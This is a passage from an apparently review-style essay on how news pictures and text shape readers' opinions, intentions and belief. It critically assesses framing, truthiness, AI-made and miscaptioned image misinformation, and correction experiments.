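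It is much less clear that the emotion then changes what people think or intend. The 2015 mediation results show only that sympathy correlated with both. In the animal-welfare study, Geise and Maubach found that the thematic picture aroused more emotion, including about half a point more anger, but produced less support for new laws. Anger did not account for the difference in support.

Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2018), in *Video killed the news article?*, showed 923 Dutch adults a story about refugees, either as an article with still pictures or as a video of just under 50 seconds. They expected pictures to work through emotion, especially in the video, and words to work through deeper processing, especially in the article. They found neither pattern. People who read the article said they were slightly more likely to help refugees than people who watched the video (2.90 against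 2.71 on a seven-point scale, p = .042), however the story was framed. Readers also reported processing the story more deeply, which statistically accounted for about half of the difference.

So readiness to act was lower with the more vivid format. The researchers argued that this supported Geise and Baden's model because text gives meaning a clearer structure. But they had also used the model to argue that videos might have the stronger effect because moving pictures stand out more. The evidence is also not independent of *Framing fast and slow*, because the article readers were probably the same people who had simply read in its Dutch experiment.

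### Separating attention from emotion

Experiments have shown that pictures can change feelings and, less consistently, that distraction can change the effects of pictures and text. But the evidence that those effects occur because people look longer, feel more strongly or know more is correlational. A photograph of victims is usually both more eye-catching and more moving than the one researchers compare it with, so they can't separate the effects of attention and emotion simply by comparing the two.

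Researchers could separate the effects of attention and emotion by pairing each of two opposing texts with a photograph of victims, an equally eye-catching but emotionally neutral photograph, or no picture. Eye-tracking would confirm that the two photographs held people's gaze equally well. If attention matters, either photograph should widen the gap between the two texts' effects. If emotion matters, only the photograph of victims should make people more willing to donate, and it should do so with both texts. A second experiment could vary emotion by asking half of the viewers to look at the victims with detachment, for the same fixed time as everyone else. If sympathy is responsible for the photograph's effect, that effect should be smaller among the detached viewers.

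Such experiments would have to be large. Suppose a text has an effect of d = 0.2 beside a striking picture and none without it. Researchers would need about 780 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,100 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If detachment halved a picture's effect, from 0.2 to 0.1, they would need about 12,500 people in all.

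## How large are the effects, and do they recur across news topics?

In experiments on other topics, pictures have changed readers' opinions as well as their intentions, which counts against the idea that text alone determines what readers think about a policy. The changes are usually small, and on some topics researchers have found none.

### The same words under different pictures

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in *Visual Bias* (Caprini, 2023) that kept the words fixed. Caprini first collected 246,663 articles that 22 American news outlets had shared on Twitter between December 2019 and December 2020. She used image-recognition software to list what each article's lead picture showed, then calculated which features were typical of Republican-leaning or Democratic-leaning outlets. In coverage of the Black Lives Matter protests, for example, the lead pictures in Republican-leaning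 outlets more often showed fire, explosions and darkness, while those in Democratic-leaning outlets more often showed protest signs and armed police.

The polling firm Ipsos then recruited 2,000 Americans for Caprini in July 2021. Participants gave their views on five issues before seeing a short news preview about each one, laid out like a Facebook post with a headline, a summary and a large picture. The words were politically neutral and the same for everyone. The picture was randomly assigned to be typical of Republican-leaning outlets, typical of Democratic-leaning outlets, or neutral. After each preview, participants answered a question using a slider.

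The table shows how much answers differed between people who saw the Democratic-leaning picture and people who saw the Republican-leaning one. A positive number means that people who saw the Democratic-leaning picture gave answers closer to the Democratic position.

| Issue | What people rated | Difference | p | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police budgets | Preferred cut, from −100 to +100 percent | 3.77 | .002 | 0.19 |
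| Iran | Chance that President Biden would revive the 2015 nuclear deal, 0 to 100 | 2.05 | .025 | 0.14 |
| Inflation | Chance of a return to pre-pandemic levels within a year, 0 to 100 | 2.39 | .039 | 0.13 |
| Covid | Blame for how health experts handled March 2020, 0 to 100 | 2.27 | .097 | 0.10 |
| Juneteenth | Support for the new federal holiday, 0 to 100 | −0.27 | .751 | −0.02 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the published standard errors, assuming three groups of equal size. It uses the spread left after Caprini adjusted for people's earlier opinions and other characteristics, so an ordinary Cohen's d would be somewhat smaller.

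The police scale is twice as wide as the others, so the first four differences are each about 2 percent of their scales. That would be a little over a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale of the 2015 experiment. The police difference sounds larger in money, because 3.77 percent of what American state and local governments spend on police is about $4.5 billion a year.

Only the result for police budgets would remain significant if each p value were multiplied by five, the number of issues. But the five results together are unlikely to be due to chance, because their average, about 0.11 standard deviations, is nearly four times its standard error. Five pairs of pictures also provide better evidence than one, although the null result for Juneteenth could be due to either the issue or that pair of pictures.

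Most of the effect came from the Republican-leaning pictures. Compared with the neutral picture, they moved answers towards the Republican side by 2.4 points on police budgets (p = .068), 2.3 on Iran (p = .010) and 2.9 on inflation (p = .009). The Democratic-leaning pictures made no significant difference on any issue, and on Iran and inflation the answers were very slightly more Republican than with the neutral picture.

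These results contradict the strong version of the 2015 conclusion, that the text determines opinion regardless of the picture. They are consistent with the 2015 data, which were too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

Caprini's experiment doesn't test the rest of the supposed division of labour between images and text. It didn't measure intentions, and because every text was neutral, it can't show how much a slanted text would have changed opinions. Pictures may also have more influence beside neutral words or a short preview than beside a 277-word article that argues for a position. Two of the five questions asked for forecasts. The two most directly about policy, on police budgets and Juneteenth, produced the largest and smallest effects.

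Caprini reports that the pictures' effect on views of police budgets was more than six times the effect of the news preview itself. This comparison is misleading. Everyone in the experiment saw a preview, so there was no group without news to compare them with. Caprini instead treats the distance between the average answer and the middle of the scale as the effect of the preview. People who saw the neutral picture wanted, on average, a police budget within 0.6 percent of the current one, and they may well have wanted that before reading anything. Dividing by such a small number gives a large ratio whatever the preview did. (Caprini does warn against concluding that slanted pictures generally outweigh slanted text.)

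Caprini also concludes that partisan pictures push the parties apart, because people respond more to pictures typical of their own side's outlets, but the evidence within each party is thin. Leaving out Juneteenth, there are eight comparisons between the Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning pictures, one for each party on each issue. Only one was significant at the .05 level, for Republicans on police budgets (p = .002).

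### Refugees in articles and videos

The experiment described above, in which 923 Dutch adults saw an article or a video about refugees, also varied the pictures and words independently. Powell and colleagues paired each of two sets of pictures, showing refugees as victims or as intruders, with each of three scripts, which presented refugees as victims, as intruders or in a balanced way. They measured support for letting Syrian refugees into Europe and intentions to share the story, donate or sign a petition. Neither the framing of the pictures nor the framing of the words had a significant main effect on either outcome.

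Participants did recognise that the two sets of pictures portrayed refugees differently (p < .001). Powell and colleagues suggest that the topic explains the result, because refugees had been in the news for years and any mention of them may have been enough to make people want to help. The Dutch participants rated their knowledge of the refugee crisis at 4.50 out of 7, well above the Americans' rating for the Central African Republic in 2015.

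Studies do not consistently show that frames work best on unfamiliar issues. The 2015 results for text alone suggested the opposite, and Caprini found no clear pattern by prior knowledge or by how much an issue mattered to people. Familiarity may still explain the Dutch result, but nobody has shown that it does.

The advantage of articles over videos was also largely limited to stories whose pictures and words carried the same frame. For those stories, readers' intentions to help averaged 2.95 and viewers' 2.49 (p = .003). Across all pairings of pictures and words, the gap was only 0.19, which implies a gap of about 0.05 in the rest. Powell and colleagues had no theory that predicted this pattern, and it may be chance. Their advice that charities should "think again" about investing in video therefore looks premature.

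### Climate change and heat waves

Researchers have varied both pictures and text most often in studies of climate change. In one experiment, Sol Hart and Lauren Feldman showed 1,575 people a news story with no picture or with a picture of solar panels, flooding, a protest march or a smoking power plant (University of Michigan, *Images in climate change stories spur readers to action*, 2016). The text covered the effects of climate change, actions to address it, or both.

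Compared with no picture, the picture of solar panels made people feel more able to do something about climate change, and this feeling was linked to stronger intentions to act. The other three pictures did not have the same effect. Text about actions also made people feel more capable than text about effects alone, and it too was linked to stronger intentions. So picture and text appeared to influence intentions in the same way, which doesn't fit the idea that pictures, rather than text, influence intentions.

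A second experiment also doesn't fit the idea that emotional effects come from the picture. Feldman and Hart (2018), in *Is There Any Hope?*, found that both pictures and texts about climate action could make people more hopeful, but only the texts reduced fear and anger. They tested whether the pictures and texts affected support for climate policies indirectly, through these emotions. They found that hope and fear could both increase support, depending on a person's politics, so a text that raises hope and lowers fear may push support in opposite directions. The Society for Risk Analysis (2017) reported that hope was associated with more support across the political spectrum, while fear made conservatives in particular more willing to compromise.

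Hart and Feldman describe effects of pictures and effects of texts, while Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019) reached a conclusion that sounds more like an interaction between the two. In *Counteracting Climate Science Politicization With Effective Frames and Imagery*, they studied messages that stress scientific uncertainty to cast doubt on the scientific consensus. They found that pictures of hazards linked to climate change could counter the effect of these messages on people's beliefs and behaviours, as measured in a survey.

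But a picture can counter a text without interacting with it. If a message casting doubt on climate change lowers belief in it by 0.3 points, and a picture of a flood raises belief by 0.3 points whatever text it accompanies, the two effects cancel out without any interaction. This matters to a newspaper choosing pictures because, without an interaction, the same picture is best for every article.

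In a larger experiment, *Positive images of heat waves reduce worry about extreme heat*, Mosallaei, Thomas-Walters and colleagues showed 3,960 American adults a message about the dangers of extreme heat and its link to climate change. Each person saw it with a negative picture (such as somebody with signs of heat exhaustion), a neutral one (such as people walking in the sun) or a positive one (such as people in a swimming pool). The message made people significantly more worried about heat waves and more convinced that climate change makes them more likely when the picture was negative or neutral, but it had no significant effect when the picture was positive.

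Mosallaei and colleagues conclude that positive pictures weakened the message. That is plausible, and it matters because news outlets often illustrate heat waves with beaches and pools. But as with the 2015 results, finding one significant effect and one nonsignificant effect does not prove that the two effects differ. The text was the same in every version, so the experiment could not test whether a cheerful picture would weaken a blunter warning less.

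This experiment used three pictures of each kind. Rutgers University reported that some of the negative pictures were much more effective than others, so the results of studies that use one photograph per frame may depend on which photograph the researchers chose. People's emotional response to the pictures did not affect whether they said they would share the post, which is some evidence against the theory that pictures change intentions by arousing feelings. The pictures had more influence on people who had never experienced a heat wave, but political affiliation made no meaningful difference.

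### Averages across many studies

A meta-analysis pooled 20 results from 12 studies, with 2,452 participants, to test whether adding a picture makes a text more persuasive. The average correlation between having a picture and being persuaded was r = .055, or a d of about 0.11, and was not significant (p = .161). The p value implies that the true d is probably between −0.04 and 0.26, so the analysis is consistent with either no effect or a small one.

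The average effect was larger for some kinds of picture: r = .077 for photographs (p = .038), .105 for pictures about health (p = .015) and .185 (d of about 0.38) for positive pictures (p < .001). The evidence for photographs is weak, since testing several kinds of picture makes it more likely that at least one will show a significant result by chance. The evidence for positive pictures is stronger, but the heat-wave experiment suggests that a positive picture may help only when it suits the message.

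The meta-analysis compares a text that has a picture with the same text without one, whereas Caprini compares one picture with another. If a photograph of victims raises support for intervention and a photograph of militants lowers it by the same amount, the average effect of adding a picture is zero. An average near zero therefore doesn't mean that an editor's choice of photograph has no effect.

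The broadest survey of framing research is Geise and Xu's review of 72 studies. It discusses how researchers have studied effects on the senses, emotions, thinking and behaviour, but doesn't pool results to estimate the size of those effects. Much of the wider research on pictures doesn't measure opinion or intention. Vosburg's *Watching the Watchers* (2024) examined 55 much-cited studies of how visual media affect people and found that the outcome measured most often was recall, meaning what people remembered or learned.

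Averages of published studies can also be too high because of publication bias, the tendency for significant results to be published more often than others. Suppose a picture's true effect is 0.1 standard deviations and many researchers test it, each with two groups of 100 people. Only about one experiment in ten will find a significant effect in the right direction. The estimates from those experiments will average about 0.35, more than three times the true effect, because in groups of that size only a difference of at least 0.28 counts as significant.

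Caprini, and Mosallaei and colleagues, preregistered their experiments, publicly recording their plans beforehand. This makes it harder for researchers to run many analyses and report only the one that worked, but they can still leave a disappointing result unpublished. Caprini's average effect, from about 1,600 people per issue, was 0.11. The eye-tracking experiment on animal welfare, with 143 students, found an effect of 0.39 on opinion. Publication bias would produce larger effects in smaller studies, but the different topics and pictures might also explain the gap.

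### How long do the effects last?

In most of these experiments, people answered questions within minutes of seeing the item. Kingsland (2023), in *The Perils and Promises of Using Online Survey Experiments*, also invited people to answer again a week later. The study replicated and extended an earlier experiment on coastal flooding, assigning 1,050 people to seven conditions that used text and pictures about how rising seas would flood American coastal communities. Kingsland asked them whether climate change is happening, how bad the effects would be and how concerned they were, but not what they intended to do.

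Both the text and the pictures changed people's answers at first, and Kingsland found signs that pictures could have stronger effects than text alone. A week later, the effects were weaker but still present. There were preliminary signs that the effects of pictures and text faded differently.

With about 150 people per condition, however, two groups have to differ by about 0.23 standard deviations for the difference to be significant, and by more if some people don't return. An effect the size of Caprini's would be hard to detect on the first day, let alone a week later. So the experiment is better evidence that fairly large effects can last a week than that small effects do. Comparing how fast two effects fade is even harder, because it requires measuring the difference between two changes.

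Outside the laboratory, a picture's influence can be large but brief. Powell and colleagues recount that the photograph of the drowned Syrian boy Alan Kurdi in September 2015 prompted a surge in donations and petition-signing within hours, followed by temporary policy changes across Europe. Europeans were not randomly assigned to see the photograph, so its effect can't be separated from that of the news of his death.

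Readers also see many pictures of the same kind over months, especially if they stick to one outlet. A 2 percent shift might fade before they see the next one, or repeated pictures might add up to a larger change. An experiment that shows one picture per issue can't distinguish between the two.

### When readers can scroll past

Nearly all the experiments described so far used forced exposure, which means participants had to look at the item they were given. In the Dutch experiment, people could not leave the video page for 55 seconds or the article page for 25. Caprini discarded answers from people who spent less than five seconds on a preview. These methods ensure that people see the item, but they cannot measure whether a picture attracts readers to it.

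A picture could increase an article's influence just by getting more people to open it. Suppose 1,000 people scroll past an article, and 40 open it when it has no picture but 60 open it when it has one. If both versions persuade one reader in 20, the plain version persuades two people and the illustrated version persuades three, or 50% more. An experiment that made everyone read the article would find no difference, because both versions would persuade the same share of readers.

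Forced exposure can also exaggerate effects, since many people would otherwise have skipped the item or left early. Powell and colleagues cite research in which visitors to news websites spent 97.5 percent of their time on text and 2.5 percent on videos. Leaving early may also change the message people receive. Ciccarone (2025) finds that the words and images in video news carry different partisan signals, and that their relative importance depends on how long people are effectively exposed to them.

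What makes people choose an item? Powell, van der Meer and Brenes Peralta (2019), in *Picture Power?*, showed 534 Americans nine Facebook-style posts about Syrian refugees and asked them to pick the three they would most like to read. The posts combined headlines that were for refugees, against them or balanced with pictures that were for, against or balanced. A second experiment did the same for gun control, also with 534 people. (They were probably the same people, since the two samples match in age, sex and education and the order of the two issues was randomised.)

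Headlines affected which news people chose far more than pictures did. People chose headlines that agreed with their views or were balanced, and avoided those that disagreed. The picture's slant made a difference only beside balanced headlines about refugees, such as "Syrian refugees: victims or threat?", where people preferred pictures that agreed with their views. On gun control, it had no discernible effect. Adding the logo of Fox News, *The New York Times* or Reuters, always matched to the headline's slant, made the effect of headlines even larger. The result for balanced refugee headlines is consistent with Caprini's finding that pictures can sway people when the words are neutral, though Caprini studied opinions rather than choice of news.

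Pictures may still attract readers. Powell and colleagues put a picture in every post, and chose pictures that people found about equally arousing and noticeable. Their experiments therefore tested whether readers use a picture's slant to decide what to read, and could not measure how many more people stop for a striking picture than for a dull one or none. They also excluded people who neither supported nor opposed admitting refugees, who may be the easiest for a picture to draw in. In an earlier study that Powell and colleagues cite, people spent longer on stories with a picture of victims than on stories without a picture, and remembered them better.

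*Selection in a Snapshot?* (2021) compared posts with and without pictures more directly, by giving 1,159 Americans a choice of political, sports and entertainment news. Adding pictures to the sports and entertainment items could make people avoid political news more. Adding them to the political items led people to choose more news that agreed with their views, but did not encourage them to read opposing views. These results varied somewhat between stories about refugees and stories about gun control.

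People who chose to read an illustrated political article reported stronger emotions and more agreement with it than people who chose a text-only version, whether or not the article matched their earlier views. But the pictures may have attracted people who were already easily moved by the subject, and those people would report more emotion and agreement even if the pictures changed nobody's mind. To separate attraction from persuasion, researchers would need to let some people choose what to read and randomly assign others to read the same articles with or without the pictures.

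## Do pictures make headlines and captions more believable?

Most of the experiments described so far measured opinions or intentions. Others have tested whether adding a picture to a claim makes people more likely to believe it, even when the picture gives no evidence for it.

### The truthiness effect

Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, showed students the names of celebrities one at a time. Half of the students were asked to judge quickly whether the claim "This famous person is alive" was true, and the other half judged the claim "This famous person is dead". Half of the names came with a photograph of the person at work, such as John Key, then prime minister of New Zealand, at a podium. These photographs were nonprobative, meaning they gave no real evidence for or against the claim.

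The researchers ran this experiment with 92 students in New Zealand and again with 48 in Canada. Both times, people were more inclined to answer "true" when they saw a photograph (partial eta squared .05 and .19). The photographs increased belief both in the claim that a person was alive and in the claim that the person was dead. If people had treated a picture of someone giving a speech as a sign of life, it should have made them less willing to believe that the person was dead.

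The effect was clearest for celebrities the students hardly knew. It also appeared with trivia. Another 70 students more often accepted difficult claims, such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches", when they saw a photograph of what the claim was about.

In a further experiment with 54 students, some saw a short description instead of the photograph. For Key, it would have read "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium". These descriptions increased belief about as much as the photographs did, although the groups were too small for a precise comparison. So the effect doesn't seem to depend on people's special trust in photographs.

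A picture's effect on belief can also last after the picture is gone. In *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time*, a 2013 paper, people judged trivia claims such as "The Mona Lisa has no eyebrows", half of them beside a related photograph. When they judged the same claims again 48 hours later without photographs, the effect was about as large as before. But some people may just have remembered their earlier answers.

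Photographs have a small effect on whether people believe a claim. King-Nyberg (2025), in *The Photo-Truthiness Effect*, puts the typical published effect size at a d of about 0.2 and warns that publication bias may have inflated it. The thesis's six preregistered experiments, with about 1,750 people in total, found effects of a similar size. In the fourth, people called 66 percent of claims true with a photograph and 63 percent without one. The fifth found no significant effect.

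Repetition mattered much more than photographs. In that fourth experiment, people who had read the claims earlier in the session called 73 percent of them true, compared with 56 percent for people reading them for the first time.

The effect also varied from claim to claim, and a few claims repeatedly seemed *less* true with a photograph. The photograph's effect on a given claim was much less consistent between experiments (a correlation of .28) than how often people accepted the claim (.82). The earlier warning against relying on a single photograph therefore applies here.

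### Ease or evidence?

One of psychologists' two main explanations for the truthiness effect is that a related picture makes a claim easier to process. A reader who sees a thermometer can more easily imagine what a claim about thermometers means, and mistakes this ease for a sign that the claim is true. The mistake is understandable, because claims that fit what people already know tend to be easier to process.

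The other explanation is that people take the picture as evidence. They usually expect others to tell them only what is relevant, so they may assume that somebody put the photograph there to support the claim. They may then search the photograph for evidence. One person in a pilot test accepted the claim about macadamia nuts because "they kind of look like peaches".

The celebrity experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, because a description of a man at a podium could either make a claim easier to process or seem to support it. Later experiments in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) compared related photographs with unrelated ones, such as a lizard beside a claim about thermometers. The table shows how each kind of photograph affected belief, compared with no photograph.

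| What each person saw | Effect of related photographs | Effect of unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Related photographs, unrelated photographs and no photographs, mixed together (4 experiments) | More belief | No clear effect |
| Claims with and without photographs, where the photographs were either all related or all unrelated (2 experiments) | More belief | Less belief |
| Only related photographs, only unrelated photographs or no photographs (2 experiments) | No clear effect | No clear effect |

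The last row is the most important. Related photographs made no difference when every claim came with one. On the researchers' measure of how strongly people leaned towards "true", related photographs had an effect of 0.17 in the middle row's experiments and −0.02 in the last row's. The gap is about three times its standard error, so this is more than a failure to reach significance.

The explanation based on ease can account for this. People notice that a claim is easy to process only when others are harder, and someone who sees a photograph with every claim has no harder claims to compare them with. If people took photographs as evidence, the photographs should still have made the claims more believable. However, Newman and colleagues point out that the result could also arise because people pay more attention to whatever changes from one claim to the next.

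In either case, pictures may add little credibility to stories on a news website that illustrates all of them, but more to posts in a feed where many have only text.

*When photos backfire* (Zhang, Newman and Schwarz, 2021) tests the two explanations more directly. In two experiments, 1,200 Americans judged claims about future prices, such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than roses". People evaluate such comparisons by starting with the thing named first and checking it against the other. A photograph of shrimp should therefore make the claim easier to process, and a photograph of roses should make it harder. If pictures increase belief by making claims easier to process, only the shrimp photograph should increase belief, but if people treat any related picture as evidence, either photograph should.

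Half of the participants judged claims about familiar goods like these, and the other half judged claims about goods that most people would struggle to picture, such as betel and leghorn. The table shows the percentage of claims that participants called true.

| Goods | Experiment | Photograph of the good named first | No photograph | Photograph of the good named second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 1 | 61.5 | 52.6 | 49.7 |
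| Unfamiliar | 2 | 58.0 | 51.0 | 52.1 |
| Familiar | 1 | 54.0 | 53.6 | 45.8 |
| Familiar | 2 | 53.8 | 52.3 | 47.0 |

Photographs of the first good named in a claim increased belief when the goods were unfamiliar, and photographs of the second reduced belief when the goods were familiar. The other differences were not significant. These results fit the explanation based on ease, since a photograph helps most when readers can't picture the subject, and a distracting photograph is most noticeable when the claim would otherwise have been easy to process.

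Supporters of the evidence explanation could reply that a photograph of roses seems to be evidence about roses, so if it makes a rise in their price seem more likely, it should make people doubt that the price of shrimp will rise more than that of roses. Zhang and colleagues answer, reasonably, that this doesn't explain why familiarity mattered. But familiarity significantly influenced the effect of photographs of the second-named item in only one of the two experiments (p = .124 and p = .037), though its influence was significant when the researchers combined them. The evidence favours ease of processing but doesn't rule out the evidence explanation.

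### From trivia to headlines

People judging the future price of betel have almost no information besides the picture. News readers may know something about the subject and can usually see who published the story, so a picture might influence them less.

Smelter and Calvillo (2020) ran four experiments with 659 people in total for *Pictures and repeated exposure increase perceived accuracy of news headlines*, and found that people rated headlines as more accurate when they came with pictures. The effect was similar for true and false headlines, so the pictures made people more trusting without much reducing their discernment, the gap between belief in true headlines and belief in false ones. In a conference poster, *The Influence of Photographs on Memory for Fake News Headlines*, Shehadeh, Burke and colleagues (2018) reported instead that photographs increased belief in false headlines much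 more than belief in true ones.

*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments that found no effect of pictures on how true people judged statements to be. People relied on whether they had seen the statement before and on its source, trusting experts and reputable outlets more. However, the researchers planned for as few as 60 participants per experiment, enough to detect medium-sized effects. The first experiment had 87, which gives at best a roughly even chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2). The results therefore show that pictures matter less than source and repetition, but they don't rule out a small effect of pictures.

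The effect may also depend on the kind of claim. Michael, Azad and Baldassari (2024), in *Decorative Images Fail to Influence Judgments about Health-Related Claims*, found no evidence of an effect in two experiments that included false claims about COVID-19. Nadarevic and colleagues cite research that found the truthiness effect for positive claims but not for negative ones. If that holds generally, decorative pictures may do little to make bad news more believable, which makes up much of the news.

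### False headlines with AI-made pictures

People can now use AI to generate a picture that appears to show the event in a false headline, so a decorative picture is a weak test of what AI can do. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, studied which of these generated pictures people find convincing. They took 20 photograph-like images that people had made with the image generator Midjourney, wrote a false headline to match each one, and added 20 real photographs with true headlines. The topics included animals, accidents and natural disasters, and the researchers avoided politics and health.

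The 212 American participants first rated how realistic and how surprising each picture was, then read its headline and rated how much evidence the picture gave for it. Afterwards they saw all 40 pairs again and rated their belief in each headline from 0 to 10.

For the false headlines, each extra point of realism went with 0.36 points more belief, and each extra point of evidence strength went with 0.29 points more, holding the other ratings constant. So someone who rated a picture 8 for realism would be expected to rate their belief in the headline 1.8 points higher than someone who rated the picture 3. Belief was not significantly related to how surprising the picture was.

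These links are correlational because the researchers had participants rate the pictures' realism rather than varying it themselves. Someone who trusts most things online may both find the pictures realistic and believe the headlines. Ordinary scenes may also look more realistic than bizarre ones, and headlines written to match them will be more plausible. The ratings of evidence are even harder to interpret because people gave them after reading the headline. A person who already believes a headline will probably see more evidence for it in the picture.

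Guo and colleagues conclude that better image generators will probably make people more susceptible to misinformation. That may well be true, but to test it they would need to randomly assign people to see the same false headline with either a realistic or a crude version of the same picture. Their experiment also can't show whether AI-made pictures are more convincing than photographs, because every AI-made picture had a false headline and every photograph had a true one. It can't show whether AI-made pictures are more convincing than no picture either, because every headline had a picture.

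Looking closely at the pictures may have made people more sceptical. Guo and colleagues recruited another 150 people, who rated their belief in the headlines without rating the pictures first. Their belief in the false headlines averaged 4.41, compared with 4.14 in the main experiment (p = .041), while belief in the true headlines was almost the same in both groups. The difference is small, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. But people in the main experiment had already seen each headline once when they rated their belief. Repetition usually makes claims seem more true, so the benefit of looking closely could be larger than the measured difference.

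### What a caption does to a picture

The words also change how people interpret the picture. In the celebrity experiments, the same photograph of a man at a podium helped some people believe that he was alive and others that he was dead, apparently because they used the claim to decide what the photograph meant.

A caption can do this more forcefully because it supplies names, places and dates. A miscaptioned picture is a real, unaltered picture with words that misstate what, where or when it shows. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) used several examples in an experiment on corrections, including a photograph of a 2020 parade in Ohio where Amish people showed support for President Trump. Its false caption said that more than 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for him in Pennsylvania in 2024.

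The photograph supports part of that caption, since it shows Amish people who seem to back Trump. A reader who checks the caption against the photograph will find that they agree, and may then accept the number, the state and the year, which even a close look at the photograph cannot confirm.

Sometimes readers' own knowledge helps them spot a false caption. Another example showed Singapore's president with the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and a caption that called Zelensky the prime minister of New Zealand. Anyone who recognises Zelensky will see the mistake at once.

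The caption may also be part of the picture. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a large survey of fact-checked claims, found that misleading images very often contained text, and that this text frequently stated the false claim itself.

Miscaptioning is only one way in which a picture can mislead. Newman and Schwarz (2024), in *Misinformed by images*, classify pictures by their relationship to the claim beside them:

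- **The picture is false**, because someone has altered or generated it. Soviet censors, for example, airbrushed the official Nikolai Yezhov out of a 1937 photograph with Stalin after he fell from favour.
- **The picture is real but slanted.** An example in Macmillan Learning's *Inflaming Images and Numbing Numbers* is a news story about a mostly peaceful demonstration, illustrated with its one violent act. Many readers will later remember mainly the violence.
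- **The picture is real but comes from a different event.** During the Israel–Hamas war in 2023, people shared old images from other conflicts as if they were new.
- **The picture is related to the claim but gives no evidence for it**, like the macadamia nuts.

False pictures and miscaptioned pictures need different remedies. Software that looks for signs of editing or AI generation may catch a false picture, but it won't detect a false caption. Neither will a label that shows only whether AI made the picture. To catch a false caption, a person or a program has to compare it with outside information, for example by finding where the picture first appeared.

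### How common are miscaptioned pictures?

In 2026, fact-checkers checked more miscaptioned media than any other kind of visual misinformation, according to data from 49 organisations worldwide that Jaidka and colleagues cite. Miscaptioned media outnumbered manipulated images and AI-generated images taken separately, but may not have outnumbered the two combined.

In older data too, real images with false descriptions were more common than manipulated or fake ones. In Brennen and colleagues' COVID-19 sample, 35 percent of items used a real image or video with a false description, and about 10 percent used a manipulated one. Dufour and colleagues analysed 135,838 English-language fact-checks, the latest from November 2023. About 80 percent of the recent claims involved pictures, video or audio, and the most common way of misusing an image was to give it a false context. AI-made content was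 rare until the spring of 2023 and then increased sharply. *Image, Tell me your story!* (2024) also found that miscaptioned images remained the most common type in its dataset, while fake ones were a low and stable share.

Image generators have improved a great deal since then, so the 2026 figures are a much better guide to the present. But all of these figures cover only claims that fact-checkers chose to check. An old photograph can be fairly easy to trace with a reverse image search, which may make fact-checkers more likely to choose miscaptioned pictures. Dufour and colleagues also counted a claim as involving media only if it would be noticeably weaker without the media. This excludes most decorative pictures, the kind that researchers use to study the truthiness effect.

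### Correcting a false claim that has a picture

Until recently, most experiments on disinformation used text alone. A 2020 experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues was among the first to compare text alone with text and pictures together. Ganapini (2020) summarised it in *The Effects and Mechanisms of Multimodal Disinformation and Rebuttals*. In Jaidka and colleagues' account of the research, people find a false claim more credible with a picture than without one. A written rebuttal makes the claim less credible, but people still find the claim more credible with the picture than without it.

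A false claim with a picture can remain more believable after a rebuttal even if the picture doesn't make people resist correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate a false claim's credibility at 3.0 out of 7 without a picture and 3.4 with one, and that a rebuttal lowers both ratings by one point. The illustrated claim is still 0.4 points more credible, but the rebuttal has worked equally well on both.

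The corrections in the experiment on AI-made pictures seem to have worked about equally well however realistic the picture was. After rating their belief, participants saw all 40 headlines again and were told whether each was true or false. Average belief in the false headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13. Once Guo and colleagues allowed for how much people had believed a headline at first, the realism of its picture did not predict how much they believed it after the correction. Realism also did not predict how well they remembered the correction a week later.

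The two-point fall probably overstates what a correction would achieve on social media. Guo and colleagues asked people to judge the headlines using the information they had just received, so the new ratings partly measured whether people followed that instruction. Participants also saw the headlines without their pictures, both during the correction and afterwards. Someone who comes across a debunked post again will usually see the picture too, which might bring back some of the original belief.

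Jaidka and colleagues tested ways to correct miscaptioned pictures in a preregistered experiment with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. They randomly assigned people to receive links to relevant sources, a written explanation, a conversation with a chatbot or no correction. The chatbot asked people to compare the picture with its caption, consider the source and weigh the other evidence, and gave its verdict only at the end.

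All three corrections made people less willing to share false claims (d ≈ 0.12). The chatbot produced the largest immediate gain in discernment, but the gain was only 0.097 standard deviations (p = .023). With a difference that small, a randomly chosen person from the chatbot group would show better discernment than a randomly chosen person from the uncorrected group about 53 times in 100.

A week later, when people judged claims without help, none of the corrections still gave an advantage. People who had used the chatbot got worse at this relative to the uncorrected group, most clearly in India and Singapore. In India, this happened even with claims the chatbot had never discussed. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that people had learned to trust the chatbot's verdict rather than to check captions themselves. That is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate trust as the cause. The chatbot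 ran on Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. A newer model might give more convincing explanations, but these would not necessarily teach people to judge claims without help.

The effects of corrections can last longer. Jaidka and colleagues cite an experiment in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom in which fact-checks still made people's beliefs more accurate two weeks later. Remembering that a particular claim is false may be easier than learning to spot miscaptioned pictures.

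## How do news stories about AI combine pictures and text?

When an article about a chatbot has a picture of a robot above it, the picture isn't miscaptioned, because nobody claims that it shows the chatbot. Critics still think such pictures mislead readers, and they say that AI stories use them whatever the text is about. Researchers have tested whether robot pictures are that common by counting pictures, and in German newspapers, at least, people were far more common than robots.

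### The complaint

AIhub's *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI* (2025) describes the usual illustrations as "blue brains, white robots, and flying maths". Better Images of AI, a non-profit organisation in London, commissions artists to make alternatives that anyone can use for free. According to Capacity's *AI's image problem*, the organisation blames photo libraries for offering too little variety. It also objects that the robots are often white, which may suggest that white people build AI for white people.

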